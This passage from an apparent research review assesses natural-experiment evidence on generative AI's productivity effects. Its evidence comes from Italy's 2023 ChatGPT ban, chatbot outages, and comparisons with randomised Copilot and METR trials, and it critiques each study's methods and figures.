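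The rise in overall output among newer users is also no longer statistically significant after the appendix's correction for the number of outcomes tested (p = 0.18). The increase in the share of their proposed changes that projects accepted remains significant after the correction, and it was about twice as large as in Holy Week 2022. This is some evidence of a real effect on quality, but it is much weaker than the 10% headline figure suggests.

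Experienced users became less likely to close issues. Over four days, their probability of closing one fell by 0.43 percentage points from an average of 1.98%, a drop of about 22%. Closing an issue often means fixing a bug, and experienced programmers may have been using ChatGPT mainly to find bugs. In a separate analysis comparing people in different countries who worked on the same projects, experienced Italians became less likely to produce any output. The estimated effect of losing ChatGPT therefore depends on the task and the choice of comparison group, even within this study.

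### Four weeks instead of four days

Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to judge the effect, because software work goes through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. They followed developers for the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks it lasted and the four weeks after it. They matched Italians with people in France and Portugal who had similar profiles, past activity and programming languages. After matching and exclusions, the main regression uses 298,632 weekly records, equivalent to following about 18,700 people for all 16 weeks, far fewer than the 88,022 users the paper cites.

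The outcome is the total number of commits, pull requests and new repositories, about 90% of which are commits. It fell by 6.4% during the ban (95% confidence interval about 2% to 10%) and returned to its earlier level once access was restored. The recovery is the strongest part of the evidence, because a permanent difference between Italy and its neighbours would not have disappeared when the ban ended.

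The weekly estimates are less tidy. They compare each week with the last week before the ban.

| Week of the ban | Change in output | Public holidays |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 April | −7.9% | Good Friday (Portugal) |
| 8–14 April | −2.9% | Easter Monday (Italy and France) |
| 15–21 April | −0.7% | None |
| 22–28 April | −7.4% | 25 April (Italy and Portugal) |

Only the first week's estimate is significant at the 5% level. A ban would be expected to cause a sharp initial loss that fades as people find substitutes. The first three weeks fit that pattern, but the fourth does not. Italy had a public holiday that week, on Tuesday 25 April 2023, and many Italians take the Monday off when a holiday falls on a Tuesday. France, which supplied about four fifths of the comparison users before matching, had no holiday that week.

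Bonabi and colleagues control for the number of official working days and estimate that each extra working day in a week raises output by 6.9%, about the size of the effect they attribute to the ban. If everyone took an extra day off that the official calendar does not include, output would therefore fall by about 6% that week, which would add about 1.6 percentage points to the average fall over the four weeks.

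The estimated fall also depends on the baseline. Relative to the comparison countries, Italian output was 6% to 7% higher seven and eight weeks before the ban than in the last week before it. This drift is as large as the estimated effect of the ban, although none of the pre-ban estimates is statistically significant, so the data pass the usual check for parallel trends. A simple average of the weekly estimates reproduces the 6.4% fall when the baseline is all eight weeks before the ban, but gives a fall of about 4% when the baseline is only the last four.

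The standard errors don't reflect this kind of uncertainty, because they treat developers as independent, while a difference in national calendars affects thousands of them at once. Two comparison countries are too few to estimate how often one country's output changes by 5% relative to the others for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Novices and the month after the ban

The fall was concentrated among novices, whom Bonabi and colleagues define as the quarter of users with the newest accounts. Novices' output fell 15.2%. Output from the middle half fell 5.0%, which is not statistically significant, and output from the most experienced quarter did not change.

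Novices' output was still 8.5% below its pre-ban level in the month after ChatGPT returned. The paper interprets this as lasting disruption to their work, which is possible because someone who abandons a project during the ban may not go back to it. But many new GitHub accounts belong to students, and a difference in term dates or exam periods would also persist after 28 April. If another cause was already lowering output by 8.5% during the ban, the ban itself would account for a fall of only about 7% (0.848/0.915 = 0.927).

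Another result from the same month shows how easily the calendar can produce an apparent effect. Reviews, issue reports and discussions, which Bonabi and colleagues call knowledge sharing, did not change significantly during the ban but rose 9.6% above their pre-ban level afterwards. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that programmers who had ChatGPT back used some of the time they saved to help others. But programmers also had ChatGPT before the ban, so its return alone does not explain a rise above the pre-ban level.

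Only the week of 13–19 May was individually significant, with an estimated rise of 21%. France had a public holiday on Thursday 18 May, and French workers often take the following Friday off too. The regression adjusts for the Thursday but not the Friday. If French developers were away and Italians were not, Italians would appear to become more helpful in the comparison.

The paper also reports that people took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, though this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Among users with intermediate experience, estimates by type of language range from a 65% fall for specialised languages to a 122% rise for scientific ones. Of these two, only the fall is statistically significant, but such extreme figures in both directions probably reflect small samples more than how people learn.

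### Which choices could reverse the sign

The most obvious difference between the two later analyses, the length of the study period, cannot explain why they disagree. The first week in Bonabi and colleagues' data includes the four working days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. Bonabi and colleagues estimate a fall of 7.9% for that week, while Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate a rise of about 5% over the four days, both relative to the preceding week.

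Counting days with any output, instead of the amount of output, could in principle make a fall in output look like a rise. If a programmer who used to upload ten commits on Monday now uploads three on Monday and three on Tuesday, her active days double while her commits fall by 40%. But Kreitmeir and Raschky also analysed the amount of output, on a logarithmic scale, and found an increase there too.

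The two studies define experience differently, but not differently enough to explain their conflicting results. An account opened in 2017 could be six years old at the time of the ban, so Kreitmeir and Raschky's less experienced half probably includes Bonabi and colleagues' novices and many of their middle group. Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell in both groups, so combining them would not produce a rise.

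The two studies' results most likely differ because they compare Italy with different countries. Holy Week reduced activity in Spain and Austria more than in Italy, which makes Italy look better in Kreitmeir and Raschky's comparison. Most of Bonabi and colleagues' comparison users were French, and French schools did not begin their spring holidays until 8 April at the earliest. Italy's Easter break started before then, which makes Italy look worse in their comparison for the same week. The French school holidays later in April would push the estimates the other way, so holiday timing cannot account for all of the 6.4%.

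Differences in the samples may also contribute. Bonabi and colleagues matched each Italian with similar people abroad and included Fridays and weekends. Running both analyses on the same days, with each set of countries in turn, would be a simple test. If the sign of the estimated effect changed with the countries, we could learn very little about ChatGPT from the ban.

Until someone does that, Bonabi and colleagues' estimate deserves the most weight, because it covers the whole ban and includes a recovery. A small fall in average output is more likely than a rise, but the evidence is also compatible with an effect close to zero. Little evidence supports the claim that ChatGPT made beginners less productive.

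### The loss per person cut off

Even a small fall in average output implies a large loss for the people affected. If 25% of Italian developers used ChatGPT in their work and the ban cut off half of them, then 12.5% of developers lost access. By the dilution formula given earlier, a 6.4% fall in the average would mean that those developers each produced about 51% less (0.064/0.125).

Losing half one's output seems too much for a chatbot released four months earlier, which people had to consult in a separate window. If the true loss were 20%, 32% of all developers would have had to be cut off with no substitute. The same assumptions give an impossible figure for novices, whose 15.2% fall would require each person cut off to lose 122% of their output. Either far more novices depended on ChatGPT than assumed, or the estimate is too large. Kreitmeir and Raschky's 10% rise also seems too large,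 since each newer user cut off would have had to become 80% more active.

The calculation weights every developer equally, while Bonabi and colleagues' measure gives more weight to those who commit more. If the 12.5% who were cut off had produced 20% of all output, their loss would be 32% instead of 51%. The lower figure is easier to believe, but nobody has measured either share. None of the three GitHub analyses observed who used ChatGPT before the ban or who stopped, so they have no first stage.

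### Share prices and financial analysts

Investors' reactions provide a different kind of evidence. Bertomeu and colleagues matched 228 Italian listed companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in Europe. They classed companies in information and in professional, scientific and technical services as highly exposed to AI, because ChatGPT could help with many of their employees' tasks. During the ban, highly exposed Italian companies lost about 9% of their stock value relative to what the comparison predicted. Other measures of exposure, such as how often a company's managers mentioned AI, gave similar results. Smaller and younger companies also did worse than larger and older ones.

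The 9% is the gap between two differences. Exposed companies in Italy lost about 4% relative to unexposed ones, while exposed companies elsewhere in Europe gained 4.7% relative to unexposed ones, so about half of the 9% comes from the relative gain outside Italy. The regression also gives more weight to companies with higher market values, so news about a few large Italian firms could have strongly affected the result. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant reaction.

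Output lost during the four-week ban cannot explain a fall this large. Four weeks is about 8% of a year. If a company's shares are worth 15 times its annual profit, losing all of its profit for four weeks would reduce its value by about 0.5%. Investors must have expected restrictions to last much longer or to return, or they were reacting to something else. Exposed companies' shares did not rebound in the two months after ChatGPT came back. That could mean investors still feared regulation, as Bertomeu and colleagues suggest, but it could also mean the fall had little to do with the ban.

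Their study of financial analysts has a better comparison group. It covers 177 analysts who forecast the results of 112 Italian companies. About a third of the analysts worked in Italy, judging by the country codes of their office phone numbers. They lost ChatGPT, while analysts abroad who followed the same companies kept it. Any news about a company reached both groups, so it cannot explain a difference between them.

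For each company and month, Bertomeu and colleagues recorded whether analysts in Italy issued at least one forecast and whether analysts abroad did. During the ban, the probability that analysts in Italy issued a forecast fell by 10.9 percentage points relative to analysts abroad. Holidays again weaken the comparison, because 25 April is a public holiday in Italy but not in the UK, and the baseline months of January to March contain few Italian public holidays.

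*The Impact of Generative AI on Information Processing*, a 2025 article by the same team, focuses on analysts and directly measures the fall in their AI use, providing the first-stage evidence that the GitHub studies lack. A drop in forecasts is much easier to attribute to ChatGPT when the analysts who issued fewer of them are also shown to have used less AI.

### Ways around the block

OpenAI blocked only Italian internet addresses, so people in Italy could regain access with a VPN. Kreitmeir and Raschky used daily Google searches to measure interest in VPNs in 25 European Union countries, and built a synthetic control for Italy from the others. On Monday 3 April, searches in Italy were 52.2 points higher than in the synthetic control, and over the working week they averaged 20.6 points higher.

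These points are on Google's scale, where 100 is the highest level of search interest in the period studied, so they do not show what share of Italians looked for a VPN or by what percentage searches rose. Searches also reflect curiosity, not just use. The decline over the following days could mean that people had found a working VPN or had given up.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also counted users of Tor, free software that hides a person's location by passing traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers, called relays. The number of Italians connecting through publicly listed relays hardly changed, but the number connecting through "bridges", relays that Tor keeps off its public list, rose by about 9.4%. They suggest that bridges made it harder for ChatGPT to detect and block Tor users.

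That explanation does not fit how Tor works. A bridge hides the point where a user enters the network, which helps in a country whose internet providers block Tor. But a website can detect only the last relay in the chain, which is on the public list whether or not the user came in through a bridge. A bridge would therefore have been no better than an ordinary relay for reaching ChatGPT. The VPN searches are reasonable evidence that Italians tried to get around the ban, but the Tor figures add little.

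Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPNs did not distort their results, because their estimate for the first week, when few people would have had time to install one, was similar to that for the whole ban. But Kreitmeir and Raschky found that searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day, and a VPN takes minutes to set up. The fall was also somewhat larger in the first week (8.7%) than over the whole ban (6.4%), as it would be if evasion grew over time. Many companies prohibit VPNs on their networks, so evasion was probably most common among hobbyists, students and the self-employed, who write a lot of public code.

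Getting around a ban also takes time, which lowers output. If a quarter of developers each spent two hours of their first two working days looking for a way back to ChatGPT, average output over those days would fall by about 3% even if all of them succeeded. Evasion can therefore exaggerate the effect of losing the chatbot in the first few days and hide it afterwards.

### Substitutes that remained available

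Italians could also have switched to another AI tool. Bonabi and colleagues say that no general-purpose alternative was available, because Google's Bard did not reach the European Union until July 2023 and Anthropic's Claude did not reach Europe until May 2024. They leave out Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which launched in February 2023 and ran on an OpenAI model, and websites that other companies had built on OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI's block applied to ChatGPT itself, and both substitutes appear to have stayed open to Italians throughout the ban.

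To test whether people switched to GitHub Copilot, they compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. Output fell 5.2% in the supported languages and 8.5% in the others. They conclude that few people switched, because the two figures are similar. The difference is well within the margin of error, but switching would also produce a smaller fall in the supported languages, so the test does not rule it out.

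The ban may have cut off fewer than the assumed half of ChatGPT's users, because VPNs, Bing and other websites were available. If it cut off only a quarter, each of them would have had to lose all of their output to produce a 6.4% fall in the average. The more effective the substitutes were, the harder it is to attribute the whole fall to the loss of ChatGPT.

### Preprints from blocked countries

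Italy's ban lasted four weeks, but OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in some countries, including China and Russia, so people there have had much longer to find workarounds. In *Where There's a Will There's a Way* (2024), Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy compared preprints from countries with and without legal access. Like Kusumegi and colleagues, they looked for words that chatbots favour, such as "delve", as signs of ChatGPT use. They estimated that authors had used ChatGPT in about 12.6% of preprints by August 2023, and that use was 7.7% higher in countries without legal access.

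The "7.7% higher" figure could be a relative difference or a difference in percentage points. The study's summary uses a plain percent sign, which normally means a relative difference, but researchers often write it when they mean points. If a quarter of the preprints came from blocked countries, a relative difference would put the shares at about 12.4% in countries with access and 13.3% in blocked ones, which are practically the same. A difference in percentage points would put them at about 10.7% and 18.4%. The cautious reading is that use in blocked countries was at least as high as elsewhere.

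Either reading implies that the block was far from complete, but only if the method works equally well for native and non-native English speakers. That is as uncertain here as in the other preprint studies.

The block may still have reduced use. Researchers in China and Russia have more to gain from a tool that polishes English than researchers in Britain or the United States. If 25% of Chinese and Russian preprints would have shown signs of ChatGPT without the block, and the block reduced this to 13%, it would have stopped about half of the use, yet the rate would still have been slightly higher than in countries without a block. Measuring what a block prevents requires an estimate of how much people would have used the tool without it, which a comparison between countries with different needs does not provide.

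## Service outages

Server outages give users far less time to adapt than Italy's four-week ban did, and they recur. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers 70 ChatGPT outages listed on OpenAI's public status page between February 2023 and August 2024. Researchers can compare each outage with the same hours on other days and average the results, so a holiday distorts one comparison rather than the whole study. The method suits any record with precise times, such as stock trades or, in principle, scam messages.

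### Dating and grading a failure

A status page shows when engineers started investigating, which can be later than when users lost the service. On 10 April 2024, complaints about ChatGPT on Downdetector, a site where people report faults, began rising at about 17:30, but OpenAI's official start time was 17:56. A gap of about 26 minutes matters little in a three-hour outage, but some outages in the studies below lasted less than 20 minutes.

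Many outages are also incomplete. OpenAI classed 28 of the 70 as major, meaning that most users lost access, and 42 as partial. When it reports reliability, it counts a minute of partial outage as 0.3 of a major one. ChatGPT had 5,185 minutes of outage in total, or 2,744 with partial minutes weighted this way, which implies about 1,700 major minutes and 3,500 partial ones. Of 30 outages of Anthropic's Claude, 28 were partial. A study that treats every outage as a complete loss of access will underestimate the effect on people who lost access.

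### Stock trading without ChatGPT

Most outage research concerns stock markets, where exchanges record the time of every trade. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, found that trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* reports that they used eight major outages in US trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours. The researchers checked the news to make sure no other services had failed at the same times. Volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level.

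The fall was larger for companies that released news that day, before or during the outage. This is the best evidence that the outage caused the fall, because investors have most use for a quick summary when there is something new to read. A market-wide lull would not obviously affect those companies more.

Trading declined only about 30 minutes after an outage began. Cheng and colleagues infer that investors used ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders, because orders placed through ChatGPT would have stopped at once. But the shortest outages had ended by then, so the decline comes only from the longer ones. If OpenAI recorded some of these outages late, the real delay was longer than 30 minutes.

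A 10% fall in trading volume seems large for a chatbot less than a year old, and the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Traders who relied on ChatGPT would have to account for 10% of all volume if they stopped trading completely during an outage, or 20% if they halved their trading. Computers at trading firms generate much of the volume without using a chatbot. Volume also rises and falls across thousands of stocks at once, so eight outages provide closer to eight independent observations than to thousands.

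### Retail investors in five-minute intervals

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) uses 21 outages from 2023 and 2024 to study retail investors, who trade for themselves rather than for an institution. Many of their trades can be identified because they usually execute off-exchange at prices a fraction of a cent better than the public quote. For each stock, the study compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same interval on the previous five trading days. During outages, the average stock had 4.1 fewer retail trades per interval, a 6.3% drop from about 65, and retail volume fell 5.6%. Both results are significant at the 5% level.

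The estimated fall in trading volume barely changed when the sample excluded companies with news, outages shorter than 30 minutes, outages that began before 10 a.m., or four outages that coincided with major economic announcements. OpenAI's reports give the causes of 11 of the 21 outages, such as software bugs and a power failure at a data centre, and none of these causes has a plausible link to share prices.

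The placebo test, which dates each outage one day earlier, when ChatGPT was working, is less reassuring. The results were not statistically significant, with t-statistics of −1.34 for volume and −1.64 for the number of trades, compared with −2.30 and −2.40 for the real outages. But both estimates have the same sign as the real effect. If the standard errors were about the same in both tests, volume was already about 3% below normal the day before an outage, and the number of trades about 4%. In that case, more than half of the apparent effect could be a decline that had already begun. Comparing each outage with days both before and after it would be a simple check.

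Other choices probably make the estimate too small. The study drops intervals with fewer than ten retail trades, which removes some moments when an outage may have reduced trading most. It also probably counts as full outages some periods when ChatGPT was working for many people. Its outages total 2,120 minutes within trading hours, more than the 1,700 minutes of major outages that OpenAI recorded at all hours over 19 of the same 24 months, even though US exchanges are open for less than a fifth of the week.

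Another team found separate evidence that retail investors used the chatbot. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that these investors' trades began to align with the sentiment AI extracted from information about companies almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, and that the alignment weakened during outages.

### Whether the lost trades were good ones

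An investor may be better off not trading, so fewer trades do not mean worse results. Both studies therefore looked at price impact, which is how far a trade of a given size moves the price. Price impact fell during outages, by 15% in the retail study. Cheng and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign of less informed trading, because trades by people who know something about a company tend to move its price further. In a 2024 draft, they also reported a smaller gap between buying and selling prices, which dealers widen to protect themselves against better-informed customers. Cheng later told SMU, the Singapore university where he works, that ChatGPT had improved market efficiency.

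Xiaoxue He interprets much the same facts as evidence of harm. In this account, ChatGPT gives many investors similar advice, so they overreact together and make trading more expensive for everyone. Price impact should fall during a ChatGPT outage under either explanation, so measuring it cannot settle the disagreement.

Later price movements are a better test, because prices should stay down if investors sold for a good reason. In ordinary periods, prices fell after heavy retail selling but partly recovered within three days, which suggests overreaction. The recovery was weaker after selling during outages, but the difference is significant only at the 10% level.

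The June 2026 slides for the study show that heavy retail buying during outages was followed, three days later, by lower returns than buying at other times (t = −2.79). The paper's text reports no significant outage effect on buying. Taken at face value, the selling and buying results mean that retail investors sold better and bought worse without ChatGPT. The table has 14 such estimates, so either result could be due to chance.

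Studies of other outcomes are more favourable to AI. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* finds that prices took longer to absorb information during outages. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025) estimates that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned annual abnormal returns 3 to 5 percentage points higher than those of other hedge funds, and uses outages to support the claim that AI caused the difference. Other kinds of funds saw no significant gain from adopting it. These results suggest that some professionals got real uplift, but they are weak evidence about the average investor.

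### Students in two Python courses

In *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) used outages to study learning. They followed 113 students in two graduate programming courses at a Dutch university in spring 2023. They could not see who used ChatGPT, so they asked it each homework question 50 times and measured how similar each student's code was to ChatGPT's closest answer. For each question, they calculated how long ChatGPT had been down between the student's first and last submissions.

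The study used the outages as an instrumental variable. Students' code resembled ChatGPT's less when the service was down, and the study used only that variation to estimate the effect on grades. The estimate for the question a student was working on is uninformative because its 95% confidence interval is wider than the whole grading scale, which runs from 0 to 1. But each additional answer identical to ChatGPT's lowered the grade on later questions by an estimated 0.06, which was statistically significant.

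That effect is very large. The estimate implies that a student whose code was 0.1 closer to ChatGPT's on each of 30 questions would score 0.18 lower on the next question, in courses where the average grade was 0.95. Outages also predicted past use only weakly, with a reported first-stage F-statistic of 5.60. Economists usually want at least 10, because a weak instrument can produce biased estimates and misleading standard errors.

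The outage measure looks faulty. It gives one student about 230 hours of cumulative outage exposure, although no student spent more than 119 hours in total between first and last submissions. Counting overlapping incident reports twice could explain this. On average, the measure shows ChatGPT down for almost a third of the time students spent on a question, whereas outages made up less than 1% of all hours in Chu and colleagues' data. Lehmann and colleagues also ran two laboratory experiments and found no significant effect of AI access on overall learning. The outage result is therefore weak evidence that using ChatGPT harmed the students.

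### The missing study of programmers and writers

The published evidence on how outages affect coding is mostly anecdotal. When Claude went down on 24 February 2026, a startup founder joked that productivity across Silicon Valley had dropped by 90%, according to NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026) analyses Reddit discussions of a ChatGPT outage in December 2024 and describes users' frustration, jokes and anxiety, but it does not measure the effect on their work.

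A useful study would need a list of people who relied on the tool before it failed. For example, researchers could compare programmers who had used Claude Code in the week before a Claude Code outage with users of OpenAI's Codex, both during the outage and during the same hours in earlier weeks. Usage logs would show who stopped and who switched to another tool. Demirer and colleagues linked similar logs to GitHub activity for their study of adoption, so the data exist, at least inside Microsoft.

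Public records could supply part of the first stage, the effect of an outage on AI use. METR put Claude Code's share of GitHub commits at about 4% in February 2026, so a serious outage should cause a visible, sudden drop in commits that name it as the author. This drop would overstate the loss of output if programmers wrote more by hand during the outage. For example, if 4 of every 100 commits disappeared and programmers added 2 of their own, the net loss would be 2.

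Measuring an outage's effect on writing would require timestamped drafts, such as an online word processor's version history, and some measure of quality. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which ten heavy users in South Korea were asked to give up chatbots for four working days and keep a diary. One student decided that her emails to her professor did not need perfect English, a change that a count of emails sent would have missed.

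### Outages at busy times

An outage is a poor experiment if whatever caused it, such as heavy demand, can also change output. In *The Pulse*, an issue of The Pragmatic Engineer, Gergely reports that GitHub's technology chief blamed the company's poor reliability in spring 2026 on the load from AI agents. According to GitHub (2025), a load spike in June 2025 caused 60% of sessions with Copilot's coding agent to be cancelled over about an hour and a half.

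When heavy demand causes an outage, comparing output with a normal period can hide the outage's effect. Suppose a group of programmers normally makes 100 commits an hour but would make 120 on a busy afternoon before a deadline. If their AI tool fails under the load and they make 105, output is 5% higher than on a normal afternoon, even though the outage reduced it by 12.5%. Chu and colleagues found that failures at OpenAI and Anthropic follow a strong weekly pattern, so researchers should at least compare a Tuesday with other Tuesdays, though this does not correct for an unusually busy Tuesday. Failures with a known cause unrelated to workload, such as a power cut, are much safer to use.

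Frequent failures also leave fewer normal hours for comparison. An independent tracker cited by Gergely measured GitHub's uptime at 85.5% over 90 days in early 2026, so some part of the site was down for about three and a half hours a day on average.

### Postponed work and rival tools

Several of the Korean diarists postponed work, and one said after the study that she should now start on it. Researchers need to follow output for at least a day or two after service returns so that they don't count postponed work as lost.

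People can also switch to another tool during an outage. One diarist normally moved from ChatGPT to xAI's chatbot Grok when she wanted another view. Switching makes the measured loss smaller than the loss from having no AI at all, and this problem has grown as rival tools have improved. One solution is to study outages that hit several providers at once. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that separates these outages from severe failures at a single provider, using records for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025.

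AI services sometimes fail at the same time, as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok did in early September 2026. But the shared cause may also disable tools unrelated to AI. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, took down ChatGPT and many other services. A fall in output that day could be due to the loss of any of these services.

Studies of coding face a further difficulty, because GitHub provides both an AI tool and the record of output. GitHub reported that an outage of almost eight hours on 17 August 2026 disrupted Copilot, pull requests, issues and logins together. Pull requests would have fallen that day even if nobody used AI. Faults at an outside supplier are more useful, because the rest of GitHub can keep recording what programmers do. In July 2025, one such fault made a Claude model unreliable inside Copilot, according to a notice reproduced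 by IsDown (2025).

### Sudden loss and the gain from adoption

Even a perfect outage study measures only the effect of suddenly losing a tool, which can be larger or smaller than the gain from adopting it.

Suppose a programmer completes 14 tasks a week with an AI agent and would complete 10 if she had never used one. Adopting the agent raised her output by 4 tasks a week. If the agent fails and her rate drops to 8 because she does not understand the code it wrote, the outage lowers her output by 6. If she instead spends the outage reviewing code the agent has already finished, and her rate drops only to 12, the outage lowers her output by 2.

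The diary study contains evidence for both possibilities. All ten participants said that chatbots had held back their skills, and a junior developer said he was unable to catch a bug. Others turned to colleagues and found them more helpful than the chatbot. The study cannot show which is more common, because it had only ten participants, all chosen for their dependence on AI. One of them also said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week.

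The percentage gain from adopting a tool can't be compared directly with the percentage loss during an outage, because the two are measured from different starting levels. Demirer and colleagues estimated that interactive agents raised commits by 109%. If an outage returned those programmers exactly to their old level, their commits would fall by 52%. A larger fall would mean they were making fewer commits than before they adopted the tool.

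Researchers could look for dependence on an AI tool by comparing recent adopters with long-standing users who use it equally often. If the long-standing users lose more productivity in the same outage, they may have forgotten how to work without the tool, or they may have been giving it harder tasks. Giving both groups the same task during the outage would help distinguish these explanations.

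## Comparison with randomised trials

If a natural experiment measures uplift correctly, its estimate should roughly match that of a randomised trial of the same tool. Code autocomplete is the best test case, because researchers have studied GitHub Copilot using trials, an event study, and both approaches inside the same companies.

### Three company trials of Copilot

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials that Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran to decide whether to adopt Copilot. In September 2022 Microsoft invited a random half of the participating developers by email and kept the others out until the following spring. Accenture started a similar trial in July 2023 and trained the people it invited. The manufacturer invited everyone in autumn 2023, but in random order, so some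 teams had Copilot about six weeks before others.

Across 4,867 developers, using Copilot raised pull requests per week by 26%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 6% to 46%. Commits rose 14%, but the confidence interval for that estimate includes zero.

Low take-up makes the trials less precise than their size suggests. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the invited developers signed up in the first two weeks, and it took two reminders in February 2023 to raise the share to 42.5%. Cui and colleagues estimate that being invited raised pull requests by 3.9% over the first 29 weeks, which is not statistically significant. Dividing this intention-to-treat effect by the difference in use between the two groups gives 22% per user, which implies that the difference averaged only about 18 percentage points. The division also raises the standard error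 from 4 points to 22. The 26% figure comes from a version of this calculation refined to give more weight to the weeks when use differed most.

The pooled figure also weights each company by the precision of its estimate. The manufacturer supplied 62% of the developers but only about 6% of the weight, because a six-week head start is too short for a precise estimate. Microsoft's 1,521 developers account for about 64% of the weight. Accenture had also abandoned an earlier trial after layoffs removed 42% of the participants. Among those who remained, the estimated effect was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points. Including that trial lowers the pooled gain from 26% to 21%.

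### The same companies without the randomisation

Cui and colleagues also analysed the data as if access had not been randomised. Their difference-in-differences analysis compares the change in developers' outcomes after they first used Copilot with the change over the same period among co-workers whose use stayed the same. The companies, tool and outcome are the same as in the trials, so this is an unusually direct test of the method. Standard errors are in brackets.

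| Change in pull requests | Randomised estimate | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +27% (13) | +8% (2) |
| Accenture | +18% (19) | +53% (9) |
| Manufacturer | +54% (43) | +2% (2) |
| Pooled | +26% (10) | +6% (2) |

The difference-in-differences estimates have far smaller standard errors than the trial estimates, but those errors account only for noise, not bias. The difference-in-differences estimates are higher than the trial's at Accenture and lower at the other two companies. If the main bias came from people adopting Copilot when they were about to be busy, they should be too high at all three. Because the direction of the difference varies, there is no standard correction to apply elsewhere.

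One possible reason the figures are low is that the regression compares late adopters with early ones whose gains are still growing, as described earlier. By this method, Copilot's effect on pull requests was 2% in a developer's first three months and 11% after that. Such growth would lower the average estimate.

The pooled estimates differ by 20 points, with a standard error of about 10, so the difference is of borderline statistical significance. The two methods may well produce systematically different estimates, but the trials are too noisy to establish this.

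### Autocomplete on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues' event study, which matched 2022 Copilot subscribers with similar programmers from a year earlier, provides a second comparison. They describe their estimates as consistent with the company trials and treat this as external validation. However, they compare their own estimate of 36% for commits with a trial result of 26% for pull requests. The two papers also share two authors, Mert Demirer and Leon Musolff. The agreement is less clear when the same outcomes are compared (95% confidence intervals in brackets).

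| | Company trials | Same companies, difference-in-differences | GitHub event study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | +26% (6 to 46) | +6% (3 to 10) | +11% (6 to 16) |
| Commits | +14% (−6 to 33) | +7% (3 to 12) | +36% (30 to 42) |

The event study's estimate for commits is higher than the estimate from the trials by slightly more than noise would explain, but much of the gap comes from how the papers calculate an average. The event study averages individual percentage changes, whereas Cui and colleagues divide the change in output by the control group's average output, which gives more weight to prolific programmers.

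A rough conversion is possible because Demirer and colleagues report results for four equal groups of programmers. The groups averaged 0.9, 3.3, 7.8 and 24.4 commits a week, and their gains were 85%, 26%, 21% and 21%. Weighting the gains by the number of commits gives

(0.9 × 85% + 3.3 × 26% + 7.8 × 21% + 24.4 × 21%) / 36.4 = 23%

This estimate is within one standard error of the trials' 14%, so the two methods give compatible results on commits. But the trials' interval is so wide that an event study finding no effect would also have been compatible with it.

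All three intervals for pull requests exclude zero. Although the trials are imprecise, they deserve the most weight here because the event study found a 22% rise in pull requests for Docker, which contains no AI.

### Experienced programmers who took longer

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial, which randomised tasks instead of people. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models.

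Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

Because the developers defined each task before it was randomly assigned, AI could not raise their measured productivity by making the code longer or splitting one job into several. With AI, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had predicted a task would take. If they also spent 19% more time, they wrote about 24% more lines per hour worked (1.47/1.19). A natural experiment that measured productivity in lines of code would have shown a large gain, even though the developers were finishing their work more slowly.

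The setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict rules for accepting changes, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They slowed down more on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues note that their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

The company trials also support this. At Microsoft, Copilot raised the output of more recently hired developers by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, and that of longer-serving developers by 8% to 13%, although none of the differences between the two groups is statistically significant. METR's developers were more like the longer-serving group and worked under tougher conditions. Two sets of trials can therefore find effects with opposite signs, so a natural experiment that disagrees with a trial does not necessarily have a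 faulty method.

### Trials that lose the keenest users

METR's second trial began in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code were coming into wide use, and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically significant.

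METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because of the refusals and withheld tasks described earlier. One participant said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another said working without AI was like walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and halves the time for the other four, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If she keeps three of those four out of the trial, AI cuts the time for the remaining seven from 14 hours to 13, so the measured saving is only 7%.

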